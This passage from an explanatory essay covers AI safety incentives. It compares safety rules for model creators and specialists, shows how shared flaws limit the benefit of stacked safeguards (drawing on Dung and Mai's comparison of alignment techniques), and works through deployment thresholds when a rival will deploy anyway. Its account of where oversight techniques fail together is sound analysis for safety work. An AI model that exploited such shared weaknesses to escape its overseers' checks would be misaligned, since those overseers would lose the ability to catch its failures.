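| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under the weak rule, the creator saves money by adding no safety, because the specialist must now meet the standard alone. The final product is less safe than it would be with no rule. Stronger rules for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off. Safety could fall in the same way inside a company if the team that writes an AI's objective becomes careless because another team will inspect the results.

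### Several safeguards with the same flaw

Safeguards, like combined reward models, help less when they share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

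Even a small chance of a shared flaw limits how much extra safeguards help. If each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing, including a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all of them, three safeguards fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if their failures were independent. Adding seven more safeguards lowers the rate only to 1.0 percent.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one shared almost all their weaknesses, including a reliance on judging work being easier than doing it. Debate between AIs and direct changes to a model's internal representations overlap much less, though both could fail if a model generalizes from its training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly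 exploratory, and it lists possible weaknesses without measuring how often techniques fail together.

Crude measures can share a flaw in the same way. The city could judge its bus network by passenger ratings, complaints and surveys on the buses, but all three leave out people who have stopped taking the bus. A household survey would probably help more than several extra measures of passengers' opinions.

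### If someone will deploy anyway

The deployment rule assumes that holding back is possible. If another developer will deploy a worse system, *S* is no longer the value of a world without such a system. Bostrom (2014) gives a related reason to study imperfect solutions: the best ones may be too difficult to implement in time.

Suppose a rival's system has a 20 percent chance of success, with *G* = 100 and *F* = −100, so its expected value is −60. Suppose also that deploying a better system would keep the rival's off the market. The chance of success needed to justify deployment then depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead if the developer holds back:

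| Chance that the rival deploys | Value of holding back | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | −48 | 26% |
| 100% | −60 | 20% |

If the rival is certain to deploy, a system with a 25 percent chance of success is a terrible prospect but still an improvement. Any remedy that raises the chance of success without making failure worse is then worth using. This is the best argument for working on crude measures that nobody would choose if they could wait. It doesn't justify the remedy that lowered the expected value from 50 to 30, because the same system is better without it.

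The table also applies only if the better system replaces the rival's. If both operate and a failure of either would be catastrophic, both must succeed. If one has a 70 percent chance of success and the other 20 percent, the chance that both succeed is only 14 percent, assuming they fail independently.

A developer's decision can also affect what the rival does. The finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) implies that a developer who moves ahead may push others to take more risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety research. Developers who all assume that someone else will deploy can therefore bring about the race they fear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and coordination can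 change these incentives, so people can partly reduce the chance that a rival deploys.
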